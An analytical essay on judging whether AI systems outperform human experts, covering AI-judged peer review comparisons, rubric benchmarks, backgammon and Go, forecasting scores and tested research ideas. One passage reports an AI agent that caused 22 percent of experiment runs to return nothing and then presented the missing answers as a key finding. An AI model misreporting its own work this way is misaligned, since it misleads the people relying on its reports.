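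*AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) claims that AI reviews of unpublished research papers are better than expert reviews, but most of its evidence depends on an AI judge. Beating ordinary peer reviewers would prove little, because they usually work unpaid and in a hurry. The human reviews in this study came instead from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that gives university faculty feedback on a draft before they send it to a journal. Specialists choose the reviewers, who are well paid, read the whole paper without knowing the author, and write at least a page and a half.

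The study covers all 124 eligible papers submitted between 2019 and 2026. Ten of them had two human reviews, so there were 134 human reviews in total. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 65 rated their review's quality as high or very high. Former journal editors told King and Worthington that the reviews were among the best they had seen.

Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each paper twice. In the matched condition, it received the paper and the same instructions as the human reviewers, but could not search the web. In the tuned condition, it used a prompt written for it and searched the web about twelve times per review. King and Worthington wrote that prompt before any judging and did not adjust it in response to the judges' scores.

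GPT-5.5 judged every pair of reviews in both orders. It identified which of seven areas, such as methods, figures and sources, applied to the paper, then ranked the two reviews overall and in each relevant area, and rated each review from 0 to 10. A review won only if GPT-5.5 ranked it higher both times. Three former editors of leading journals also judged ten randomly chosen pairs, without knowing that an AI had written one review in each.

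| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5's overall preference | Claude in 132 pairs, the human in none, 2 undecided |
| Former editors' preference | Claude in 26 of 30 judgments |
| Incorrect claims in Claude's matched reviews | 57 of 1,039 (5.5 percent) |
| Incorrect claims in the human reviews | 152 of 956 (15.9 percent) |

The counts come from EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026), which also notes, without explaining the difference, that a chart in the paper appears to show 134 wins out of 134. In the chart on King and Worthington's own page, Claude's reviews ranked higher in 87 to 100 percent of pairs, overall and in every area.

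### Does the lead survive the objections?

GPT-5.5 might simply favor AI prose. King and Worthington had the human reviews rewritten in the AI's style, and also compared reviews of similar length. Turner (2026) reports in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* that Claude kept its advantage both times. This makes it unlikely that wording or length alone produced the result.

The rewriting does not change which points a review makes. Baumann and colleagues found that AI reviewers use stock questions that suit almost any paper. The phrase "how does the method handle" appeared in Claude's reviews of 21.7 percent of the papers, while the most common phrases in human reviews appeared in fewer than 1 percent. GPT-5.5 may rate Claude's points highly because it would have made the same ones. King and Worthington chose a judge from another company to avoid favouritism, but models from different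 companies can still favour the same kinds of points. Li (2026) makes this objection too in *Is AI review better than human review?*

In the main comparison, GPT-5.5 saw only the reviews, so it couldn't tell a sharp criticism from a plausible but mistaken one. *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026) describes a later check in which GPT-5.5 also had the full paper and still preferred the AI review in at least 132 of the 134 pairs. Missing information therefore doesn't explain the preference, but a taste shared with the AI reviewer still could.

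The claim check is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on which review people prefer. A claim counted as incorrect when the paper contained evidence against it, and the human reviewers made such claims almost three times as often. Claims that nobody could verify from the paper stayed in the totals but didn't count as errors. A reviewer who says that an idea is old, or that a method fails in practice, often relies on knowledge from outside the paper, so the check is least informative about the comments for which authors most need an expert.

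The editors are the only human judges. Their 26 choices out of 30 are well above half, but if all three judged the same ten pairs and mostly agreed, the evidence is closer to nine wins out of ten, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 55 percent to almost 100. The editors had not read the papers, and Li argues that they therefore could not judge the scientific depth of the reviews. Erz (2026), in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, relays two further objections, that the editors may have been outside their own fields and that a language model had drawn up the areas for judging. He still credits King and Worthington with a wide range of robustness checks.

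Studies with better-informed judges have found less one-sided results. Carnegie Mellon University reports such results for GPT-5.2 on the page for its Paper Reviewer tool. Scientists in that study rated individual criticisms from reviews of published papers.

| Reviewer | Criticisms that were correct (%) | Significance (0–2) | Criticisms with sufficient evidence (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3 | 1.39 | 92.2 |
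| GPT-5.2 | 86.2 | 1.61 | 97.1 |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1 | 1.30 | 89.7 |

GPT-5.2's criticisms were more significant than those of the top-rated human, but less often correct. Its whole reviews matched or beat the top-rated human's on 48.6 percent of papers and the lowest-rated human's on 73.4 percent. Part of the difference from King and Worthington's result comes from how the human reviewers were chosen. Choosing the top-rated reviewer after the ratings are known lets the humans benefit from luck, while rapidPeer usually supplied one reviewer per paper, chosen in advance. GPT-5.2 is also an older model than Claude Opus 4.8. Still, a win rate of nearly 100 percent against good reviewers seems less reliable when closer scrutiny of a similar task produced such different numbers.

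Authors know their own papers best, but they disagree about whether human or AI reviews are better. Li cites one study in which authors rated human reviews higher on everything except clarity and politeness. Baumann and colleagues report that authors preferred the AI reviews on six of nine criteria at the AI conference AAAI-26, which added an AI review to the human reviews of some 23,000 papers. The same authors complained of nitpicking and weak judgment of the big picture in the AI reviews. Li concedes that authors also have a reason to favor reviews that require less work.

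King and Worthington did not measure whether authors revised their papers differently after an AI review, or whether the papers got better. A review can seem useful without being useful, just as research ideas that experts rated above others have lost that advantage when people carried them out. Researchers could test this by randomly giving authors one kind of review or the other, then asking specialists to compare the revised papers without knowing which kind each author had received. King and Worthington caution that the result may not hold outside rapidPeer and the social sciences. They disclose a conflict of interest because they created and run the service, though the result is hardly favorable to it.

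On balance, this is good evidence that Claude makes fewer false statements about a paper than a well-paid reviewer, and fairly good evidence that experienced editors prefer reading its reviews. It is much weaker evidence that Claude surpasses the best reviewers, because most papers had only one human reviewer and nobody identified which reviewers were best.

### Controls on style, and their limits

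Rewriting is the most direct way to separate style from content. In the earlier example, rewriting the expert's reports in the model's style would remove the 1.6 units that came from polish and leave the model's true disadvantage of 0.5. The model's win rate would fall from 75 to 38 percent. But rewriting can also change the content. A language model may repair an error without being asked, or soften an objection until it no longer identifies a problem. Evaluators can estimate this damage by also rewriting the model's reports in the style they already have. If that changes how often the reports win, the rewriting has altered more than style.

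When there are too many answers to rewrite, evaluators can adjust for style statistically. LMArena, a public site where people vote between two chatbot answers, estimates each chatbot's strength with a Bradley–Terry model that includes differences in length, headings, bold text and lists, so that it can remove their effects. Like the regression in the law study, this adjusts only for measured features, and it can take away credit that longer answers deserve for covering more.

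Showing each pair in both orders, as King and Worthington did, removes any advantage from coming first, but not a preference for AI prose, which stays the same in either order. Giving judges whole documents and more time helps them find errors, as it did in translation, but only errors they can recognise.

Checking claims one by one removes most of the effect of persuasive writing on a verdict, because fluent prose can't make a false statement about a table true. But it doesn't show which claims matter. A review with forty correct but trivial remarks would pass, while one with a single decisive objection and two minor errors would look unreliable. For this reason, the scientists in CMU's study rated significance separately, which again relies on expert opinion.

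Evaluators can avoid opinion almost entirely by planting errors and counting how many a reviewer finds. In *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, Hamroun (2026) put one methodological or statistical flaw into each of 200 articles from leading journals. Four AI models caught between 17.0 and 60.5 percent of the flaws. Depending on the model, 17.5 to 100 percent of reviews of the original articles recommended major revision or rejection, so evaluators also need to count false alarms. No human reviewers took the test, so it can't rank the models against people, but adding them would be straightforward. The test can show that a model finds known kinds of error more reliably than experts do, but it can't show that a model finds errors no expert would have thought to plant, because somebody has to know how to make each flaw.

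## Rubrics, professional standards and good work that experts mark down

A rubric is a list of criteria that graders use to score a piece of work. Breaking one large judgment into many small ones makes grading more consistent. For example, two lawyers who can't agree on which memo is better may still agree on whether a memo states the notice period. But a rubric has the same limit as a test with planted flaws, because somebody has to think of every item beforehand.

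### How a rubric turns work into a score

Experts read the task, list what a good answer should contain or avoid, and give each criterion a weight. A grader, who may be a person or a model, then decides which criteria the answer meets. With wᵢ for the weight of criterion i, and mᵢ equal to 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not, a common formula is

$$\text{score}=\frac{\sum_i w_i m_i}{\sum_{w_i>0} w_i}$$

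Criteria with negative weights describe faults. Suppose a memo can earn 5 points for the right notice period, 3 for the right payment terms and 2 for plain language, and loses 4 for citing a case that doesn't exist. A memo that earns only the first two awards and cites an invented case scores (5 + 3 − 4)/10, or 40 percent.

Other rubrics have a threshold. The freelance marketplace Upwork had experts write 5 to 20 criteria for each of 322 real jobs. The experts sorted these into critical, important, optional and pitfall criteria, according to People Managing People's *What Your Agents Can’t Finish Without You*. A job that failed a critical criterion did not count as complete, however well it did on the others. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical test, has 30 criteria per case and gives no credit to an answer that meets fewer than 10.

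The weights in a rubric are expert opinions. *GAPS* (2025) objects that the doctors who write medical rubrics give no clear reason for ranking one point above another, and derives its criteria from published guidelines instead. These criteria are easier to justify, but an answer that improves on the guideline may lose points for departing from it.

### Two answers with full marks

Suppose a company wants a supply contract reviewed, and senior lawyers write ten criteria for grading the memos, worth one point each. Memos A and B both meet all ten. Memo B also points out that two clauses forty pages apart together let the supplier end the contract in the company's busiest month. Any client would prefer memo B, but both memos score 100 percent because no criterion covers this problem.

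Memo C also identifies the trap. One criterion requires a cap on price rises, but memo C recommends a fixed price, which the supplier would accept and which protects the client better. Memo C therefore meets only nine criteria and scores 90 percent, ten points less than memo A.

The lawyers could read the memos, add a criterion for the trap, and then mark every memo again. They should not know who wrote each memo, or they might add only criteria that favour one side. Even then, a grader has to recognise the trap as a real problem.

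Rubrics leave the least room for a model to outscore experts when the experts already score near the maximum. On *DistressBench* (2026), a test of how well models support people in crisis, answers prepared by clinicians scored 98.7 percent and the best model scored 88.4 percent, so no model could beat the clinicians by more than 1.3 points. But the clinicians, unlike the models, could see the rubric, and 659 of their 718 answers began as drafts by a model. *DistressBench* therefore treats the 98.7 percent as evidence that the criteria can be met rather than as a human baseline.

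### Could doctors improve the models' answers?

OpenAI released *HealthBench*, a much larger medical test, in 2025. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, 262 doctors from 60 countries helped create its 5,000 conversations and wrote 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation. A criterion might require an answer to include a particular fact or avoid technical jargon. According to HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-4.1 checks which criteria an answer meets, and the score is the points earned as a share of the maximum.

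GPT-4.1's decisions matched doctors' decisions about as often as doctors matched one another. That may be an easy standard to meet. *A rubric-based controlled comparison of frontier language models* (2026) cites another study in which emergency physicians gave exactly the same score for a final diagnosis only 52.6 percent of the time.

OpenAI also asked doctors to write their own answers and to edit answers from models. With models from September 2024, the edited answers scored highest and the doctors' unaided answers lowest. By April 2025, unedited answers from OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1 were outscoring the doctors' answers.

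Editing an answer is a useful test because a doctor only has to find something to fix. If the edits raise the score, doctors can still see flaws that the rubric counts. If edits stop raising the score, the doctors may have nothing left to improve, or they may be making improvements that earn no points because nobody thought to include them in the rubric. Other doctors could tell which is happening by comparing the edited and unedited answers blind.

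Doctors score poorly on criteria written by doctors partly because, as OpenAI points out, they don't normally write chat-style answers. They also want different things in an answer. If three doctors each list ten points, five shared by all three and five unique to each doctor, the combined rubric has 20 criteria. Each doctor's own answer meets ten of them, or 50 percent. A model that covers all 20 scores 100 percent, but a patient might have been better off with ten.

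### The professional version

The newer *HealthBench Professional*, from April 2026, uses questions that clinicians ask in their work. *InclusionMed* (2026) describes its 525 cases and notes that the scoring adjusts for the length of the answer, which should reduce the reward for including everything. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* gives these scores:

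| Who answered | Score (0–100) |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 |
| GPT-5.4 alone | 48.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 |
| Doctors, with unlimited time and web access | 43.7 |
| Grok 4.2 | 36.1 |

OpenAI's system scored 41 points below the maximum, so the ceiling did not limit its score. About a third of the examples came from doctors who were looking for the models' weaknesses, and OpenAI gave extra weight to the hardest conversations. Both choices probably lowered the models' scores more than the doctors', which makes the 15-point lead more impressive.

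However, OpenAI built both the test and the winning system, and no other model led the doctors by more than about five points. The Decoder says it is unclear how much of the clinical version's advantage over plain GPT-5.4 comes from the clinical setup and how much from the test's design. The scores are fairly good evidence that the system's written answers cover more of what doctors ask for than a typical doctor's do. We can infer little from them about the best doctors, because the doctors' 43.7 is an average.

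### Work that an employer would accept

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, judges AI models by the standard it sets for its own employees. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks based on its staff's work, such as designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much background information as a new employee gets, and one attempt without human help (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*).

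*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65 percent of the rubric items on average. A score of 100 percent would mean Epoch could hand the task over. Epoch would have rejected the models' work or sent it back for revision every time if an employee had submitted it.

A second round in November included newer models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that again none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. Epoch's staff graded the work by hand. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results.

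One serious failure can make a whole piece of work unusable, so an average of 82 percent may be further from passing than it sounds. Suppose each task has ten items, and that a model's success on one item doesn't depend on its success on the others.

| Average share of items met | Chance of meeting all ten |
|---|---|
| 65% | 1% |
| 82% | 14% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

Real rubric items differ in difficulty. Hong and colleagues found that models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into workable experiments. A model that always fails the same hard item will never pass, even if it meets all the others.

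### Failing the standard, and passing it

Some of the models' failures were clear errors rather than matters of taste. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on the tested models' output so low that 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as a key finding about what the tested models could do. Anyone can check that a run returned nothing, so it is very unlikely that Epoch's researchers were marking down an insight they had failed to understand.

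The graphics are a less clear case. Fable 5.1 made a crowded chart where an Epoch designer made a simple one, and Epoch preferred its designer's. That preference is probably right, but the graders were also judging by their own house style. Epoch could test it by showing each chart to a separate group of readers and asking what they learned from it.

Hong also found that models preferred their own output to human work that the staff judged better. A model that had surpassed the staff would also prefer its own work, so the disagreement alone doesn't show who is right. This is why failures that anyone can check matter so much.

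A model that met every item on the rubric would have shown that its work was acceptable. Epoch's best researcher and a competent newcomer could both do that, so a perfect score would not show that the model was better than either of them.

Epoch also removed a basic charting task from the October evaluation because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first attempt. Dropping tasks that models have mastered makes sense for tracking what is left to automate, but it means that models fail more consistently on the remaining tasks than across all of Epoch's work.

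### An opening that backgammon experts had rejected

Graders at Epoch or in a hospital decide both what to look for and whether they have found it. Game experts also have firm views about good play, but the results of games can prove them wrong.

*Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes a backgammon program that learned by playing against itself. Its neural network estimated the expected result from each position. Training moved each estimate closer to the next one in the game, and the final estimate closer to the actual result.

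For 30 years, nearly all backgammon experts had played an opening roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 by moving a single piece from their 6 point to their 5 point. This play, called slotting, loses ground if the opponent hits the piece but leads to a strong position if the opponent misses. TD-Gammon rated it better to split the two pieces furthest back, by moving one of them from the 24 point to the 23. There are 15 possible opening rolls, so the choice between these plays comes up in one game in five.

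The evidence for splitting came from a rollout, in which a computer plays the game to the end from each candidate move thousands of times with different dice rolls. The move with the best average result is judged the best. In 1992 the former world champion Bill Robertie published a TD-Gammon rollout that favoured splitting. A few top players tried splitting and did well in tournaments, and Tesauro writes that slotting had virtually disappeared from tournament play by 1995.

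Experts also approved a weaker move in a major backgammon final in 1988. Joe Sylvester, then the world's highest-rated player, rolled a double four and made the play that looked obvious, and three world-class commentators, including Robertie, agreed with it. TD-Gammon later recommended moving two of the four pieces differently, and its rollout estimated the gain at nearly a tenth of a point.

These rollouts were not fully independent, because TD-Gammon played both sides. If it misplayed the positions that follow from a move, the rollout would be wrong about that move too. Tesauro reports that experts trusted rollouts even by intermediate programs in most ordinary positions, since both sides play with the same weaknesses. Tournament results also supported splitting, but the rollout is the only evidence he gives for the 1988 play.

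TD-Gammon had not clearly surpassed the best players overall. Its latest version lost to Robertie by one point over 40 games, too few to separate skill from luck with the dice. Kit Woolsey, one of the world's top players, wrote that the program's positional judgment was "far better than mine" but that he was still better in some technical areas. So a model can be better than the best experts at one kind of decision without beating them overall.

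### If experts had had the last word

Tesauro's earlier program, Neurogammon, suggests what would have happened. It learned from recorded expert games, so the experts' choices counted as correct, and it reached a strong intermediate level. A network that started with only the raw board and learned from its own games became about as good. When Tesauro added Neurogammon's hand-built descriptions of important features of a position, the network became far better than Neurogammon. Expert knowledge helped, but treating expert moves as the right answers had probably held Neurogammon back.

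An evaluation could have done the same damage. If a panel of experts had graded opening moves in 1990, they would have marked TD-Gammon down in a fifth of its games for a play that nearly all experts later adopted, and a developer who wanted higher marks would have trained it to slot instead.

Move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which looked like an input error, is a more famous case but weaker evidence. Google DeepMind (2026) calls the move decisive, and Gigaom's *AI Minute* puts the chance that a human would have played it at 1 in 10,000. Graders who scored moves by how often strong players choose them would have scored it near zero.

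AlphaGo's win doesn't show that any one of its moves was good. Future of Life Institute's *The human dethroning continues* quotes Lee as saying he had not felt ahead at any moment "from the very beginning of the game", so AlphaGo may already have been winning before move 37. Modern engines also rate other moves about as highly, so move 37 may not have decided the game.

If the commentators could have vetoed the move, AlphaGo would have played a more ordinary one and might well have won anyway. A veto would have done more harm in backgammon, because players would have kept slotting and nobody would have collected the tournament results that changed their minds.

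According to Gigaom, Lee Sedol looked at move 37 for a while and came to see its brilliance. He had lost to AlphaGo the day before, so he had good reason to look again. A lawyer who gets strange advice from a model with no record of beating experts will probably mark it wrong without reconsidering it.

### Most moves that experts call bad are bad

These examples are famous because the experts were wrong. Few people remember the odd moves that were bad, and TD-Gammon made plenty of them. Robertie found small errors in its endgames and in its decisions about doubling the stakes. AlphaGo lost its fourth game to Lee, and Go Magic's *Lee Sedol vs. AlphaGo* notes that an earlier version made mistakes in its match against the European champion Fan Hui.

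Winning a game doesn't always show whether a particular move was good. AlphaGo won the fifth game after making an odd early move, and Google's *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge* (2016) leaves open whether that move was an error or a good new idea.

An expert's disapproval is therefore evidence against a move, but its strength depends on who is playing. Suppose three models each make 1,000 moves, and experts condemn ten good moves by each model. The models differ only in how many bad moves they make that the experts also condemn.

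| Model | Bad moves condemned | Good moves condemned | Share of condemned moves that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 190 | 10 | 95% |
| Strong | 30 | 10 | 75% |
| Very strong | 5 | 10 | 33% |

The experts are no worse at judging moves in the last row than in the first. They condemn fewer moves there because the model makes fewer mistakes, so the ten good moves they wrongly condemn are a larger share of all condemned moves. Someone who learned from weak models that condemned moves are nearly always bad would be wrong about two in three of the very strong model's condemned moves.

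Evaluators need not side with a strong model whenever experts object. They can test a sample of the disputed choices, as backgammon players did with a few hours of computing per move and then in tournaments. A player who was wrong to try the new opening would have lost only a few points, but a surgeon who tries a model's strange recommendation puts a patient at risk. Experts are therefore often least willing to run such tests when they most need to know whether the model is right.

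## Letting later outcomes decide

Tournament results and rollouts persuaded backgammon experts to change their opening. Many professional judgments can also eventually be checked against a result, such as a court ruling, a biopsy or a company's reported profits. Outcome resolution means scoring a judgment by what later happens instead of by what experts think of it. The evaluator records each judgment before anyone knows the outcome, then scores it afterward with a rule chosen in advance. Most of Meehl's comparisons of clinicians with formulas worked this way.

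### Why honest probabilities score best

The Brier score grades a probability forecast by degree, rather than as right or wrong. It squares the difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A lawyer who gives a client an 80 percent chance of winning scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the client wins and 0.64 if the client loses. Someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25 whatever happens.

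Suppose the lawyer believes the chance is q but states p. The score the lawyer should then expect is

$$q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2=(p-q)^2+q(1-q)$$

The stated probability affects only the first term, which is zero when p = q, so the lawyer does best by stating the probability they believe. Using the plain distance between forecast and outcome as the penalty would reward exaggeration. A lawyer who believed 80 percent would expect a penalty of 0.32 for saying so and only 0.20 for claiming certainty. Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe.

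The second term is uncertainty that nobody can remove. A forecaster who knows that the true chance is 80 percent will still average a Brier score of 0.16, so a score means little unless it can be compared with someone else's on the same questions.

### How many questions it takes

Only questions on which two forecasters disagree can show which is better, and one such question provides very little evidence. Suppose an event has a true chance of 70 percent, a model's forecast is 70 percent, and an expert's is 60 percent. The model's Brier score is better by 0.07 if the event happens, and the expert's is better by 0.13 if it doesn't. Although the model's forecast is exactly right, it scores worse than the expert's three times in ten, and its average lead is only 0.01.

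To find a lead of that size, an evaluator needs enough questions for the luck to cancel out. With δ for the average difference between the two forecasters' scores and σ for the standard deviation of the differences, the number of independent questions is about

$$n=\left(\frac{(1.96+0.84)\,\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

The 1.96 limits the chance of reporting a nonexistent difference to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real one. A reasonable value for σ is 0.15.

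| Average difference in Brier score | Independent questions needed |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | about 70 |
| 0.02 | about 440 |
| 0.01 | about 1,760 |
| 0.005 | about 7,060 |

*How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, reports a Brier score of 0.101 for GPT-4.5, the best model, which is roughly 0.02 worse than the score of top human forecasters. As models approach the level of the best forecasters, this gap shrinks, and each halving of it quadruples the data needed to detect it.

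The evaluator needs even more questions when some of them concern related events, because much of the same luck affects all the questions about one election or one central bank. If questions come in groups of ten, and the score differences within a group have a correlation of 0.2, the evaluator needs 2.8 times as many questions, or about 4,900 instead of 1,760.

### Forty wins out of fifty

Many wins can still be unimpressive if the opponent has a known weakness. In *I tested an AI startup that claimed it could beat Wall Street*, Roberts (2026) reports that the start-up Samaya's AI beat Wall Street's earnings estimates 40 times out of 50. Coin flips would do at least that well about once in 84,000 tries.

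About three in four large US companies report profits above the analysts' consensus, partly because companies steer analysts toward targets they can beat, so coin flips are the wrong comparison. If winning meant coming closer to the reported figure, a rule that added a tiny amount to the consensus estimate each time would win about three times in four, and would win at least 40 out of 50 about a quarter of the time. Samaya's AI may well be much better than that rule, but to show it, someone would have to enter the rule in the contest or compare the sizes of the errors.

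Betting profits have a similar problem. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026), a founder says his AI turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on the betting site Kalshi. At fair odds, any betting strategy has at most about a 1 in 57,000 chance of doing that ($35 divided by $2 million). The result would be strong evidence of skill if the forecaster had been named beforehand, but it is weaker for someone met at a prediction market conference, because sites like Kalshi have a great many users and those who lost money had less reason to attend. A list of all the AI's bets, with the odds at the time, would be much more informative than the total.

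### Winning the Metaculus Cup

The forecasting site Metaculus runs a seasonal Cup of about fifty questions, open to both people and bots. AI systems took the top two places in September 2026, the news agency AFP reported. It was the first time an AI had won, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reproduces the leaderboard from 20 August, when a bot called laertes was first with 661 points and a human was second with 621. AI agents held five of the top ten places.

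Finishing first in a large field depends partly on luck. If a bot competes against 500 people of equal skill and is better than all of them by as much as luck typically moves a season's score (one standard deviation), it will win only about 3 percent of the time, because at least one of the 500 will almost always be very lucky. The winner of such a contest is usually not the best forecaster. Several bots finished near the top, which is better evidence than the win because they would all have had to be lucky at once, though bots built on the same few language models share some of their luck.

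The field also consists mainly of individuals, and a team is harder to beat. If K forecasters give probabilities pᵢ with average p̄, and o is the outcome, then

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_i (p_i-o)^2=(\bar p-o)^2+\frac{1}{K}\sum_i(p_i-\bar p)^2$$

The left side is the members' average Brier score, and the first term on the right is the score of their averaged forecast. The averaged forecast's score is lower, and so better, by the variance of the members' forecasts. Suppose three people say 60, 80 and 100 percent, and the event happens. Their individual scores average 0.067, while the averaged forecast of 80 percent scores 0.04. A bot could therefore score better than every member of a team over a season and still score worse than the team's averaged forecast.

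### Ten professionals against ten bots

In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), Metaculus also makes the harder comparison, between a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots. On a yes-or-no question, the head-to-head score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities the two teams gave to the actual outcome. This is also a proper scoring rule.

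| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

If the professionals gave a 60 percent probability to what happened, a bot team 20 points behind them would have given it 49 percent. A team 0.26 points behind would have given it 59.8 percent.

The bots have clearly improved since 2025, but it is harder to say whether they now match the professionals. Wilson gives a p-value of 0.935 for the summer difference, which implies a standard error of about 3 points, so the data are compatible with anything from a 6-point lead for the professionals to a 6-point lead for the bots. The spring comparison, which used 99 questions, was somewhat more precise. Its scores varied by about 18 points from question to question, so confirming a true gap of 1.25 points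 would take about 1,650 questions, or more than sixteen seasons of that size.

Metaculus picks the bot team by its scores on questions the professionals didn't answer, then compares the teams on other questions. This avoids a mistake in the comparison with law professors, where the best professor's score included some luck. The choice of bots matters a lot, since a team of all 274 scored −12.08 in the summer.

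Individually, the professionals still look stronger. Four of the ten beat every individual bot in the summer, down from nine of ten in the spring. But the professionals could see and discuss one another's forecasts, so their individual scores already reflect some of the team's knowledge, while each bot worked without the others' forecasts. The team comparison is therefore fairer, and it suggests that a group of selected bots forecasts about as well as a group of selected professionals on questions that resolve within a few months.

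### An opponent from 2024

The Forecasting Research Institute runs another comparison, ForecastBench, which tests AI systems against superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting tournaments. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, was the first AI to place ahead of the superforecasters' median forecast on questions taken from prediction markets.

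The superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, and the newest systems answered questions that didn't exist then. The Institute compares the two groups by statistically adjusting for question difficulty, but warns that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for the fall.

*Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, raises two more objections. The firm sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a stake in the answer. The first objection is that the 2024 forecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although teams that discuss and update do better. This objection is sound, because the benchmark was the median of individual forecasts, not the forecast of a panel working together. The second is that the Metaculus professionals lead "by a large margin", which was true in 2025 but not in either 2026 season.

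The other objection is that a model can copy the market. Forecasts by GPT-4.5, an earlier model, had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was shown. A model that repeats the price matches the crowd's accuracy without adding any judgment, and a proper score doesn't detect the copying. Evaluators could hide the prices, or give credit only for improving on them. Good Judgment points out that superforecasters did improve on them in September 2025, when they gave a US interest rate cut a probability of 100 percent and the market price implied one in the low 90s. That improved on the market's Brier score by less than 0.01 on one question, and the penalty would have been a full point if there had been no cut.

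Outcomes can reveal errors that humans and models share, which no panel or answer key can do. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. One of his examples is a summer 2026 forecast that gave AI only a 5 percent chance of solving a Millennium Problem, one of a short list of famous open problems in mathematics, by the end of the year. A single miss of this kind proves little, since events with a 5 percent chance do happen, but repeated misses in the same direction are hard to explain by luck.

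### Research ideas before and after the experiment

Few research ideas can be settled by a yes-or-no question, but they can be tested by carrying them out. In a 2024 study by Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto, experts rated ideas for research on language models without knowing whether they came from human experts or an AI system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They rated the AI system's ideas as more novel and gave them higher average scores for excitement and expected effectiveness.

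In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) then had 43 researchers carry out the ideas. Each researcher was randomly assigned one idea, with 19 ideas coming from people and 24 from the AI. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours running the experiments and writing a short paper. They could change details such as the dataset but not the proposed method. Fifty-eight reviewers who didn't know where the ideas had come from scored the papers and the code from 1 to 10.

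| | Human ideas, before | AI ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 5.78 | 4.90 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 5.65 | 4.48 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 6.00 | 4.78 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 5.38 | 3.97 | 3.41 |

The AI's ideas initially led on every measure but ended up behind on all of them. On effectiveness, they went from 1.17 points ahead to 0.66 points behind. The original ratings were therefore at least partly a case of false superiority.

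Whether the reversal is statistically significant depends on whether each review or each idea counts as a data point. If each of the 181 reviews counts separately, the human ideas score significantly higher after execution on everything but novelty. But four or five reviewers read each project, and a project that failed disappointed all of them, so the reviews aren't independent. With one average score per idea, none of the final differences is significant, but the AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures. So the AI ideas lost their lead after execution, but it's unclear whether they were actually worse than the human ideas.

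Before the experiments, reviewers often assumed that a method would work. One wrote that an AI idea's merit was "entirely dependent on how the experiments turn out". Afterwards, they could see small gains, missing comparisons and heavy computing requirements. Some AI ideas also included studies with native speakers or other experts that were too expensive to run, so the researchers replaced these with automatic scoring in six projects. When Si and colleagues excluded those six, scores still fell more for AI ideas than for human ideas.

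The final scores are still expert opinions, though better-informed ones, and a reviewer who underrates an unusual result will underrate it in a finished paper too. The study also covers only prompting techniques and a model from 2024, so it is weak evidence about the ideas of current models. It is better evidence about the experts, whose scores before execution correlated only weakly with the scores afterwards. For the AI's ideas, the correlation on excitement was negative. This gives reason to doubt answer keys like the one in Baig and colleagues' test of research taste, which consist of opinions about proposals nobody has carried out.

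### Predicting what an experiment found

Running experiments takes months, but forecasters can be tested on thousands of finished ones whose results they may not know. For *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024), Luo, Rechardt and colleagues took abstracts from the *Journal of Neuroscience* and made a second version of each with altered results. An altered abstract might report that activity in a brain region fell when it had risen. Models and experts had to pick the version with the actual results.

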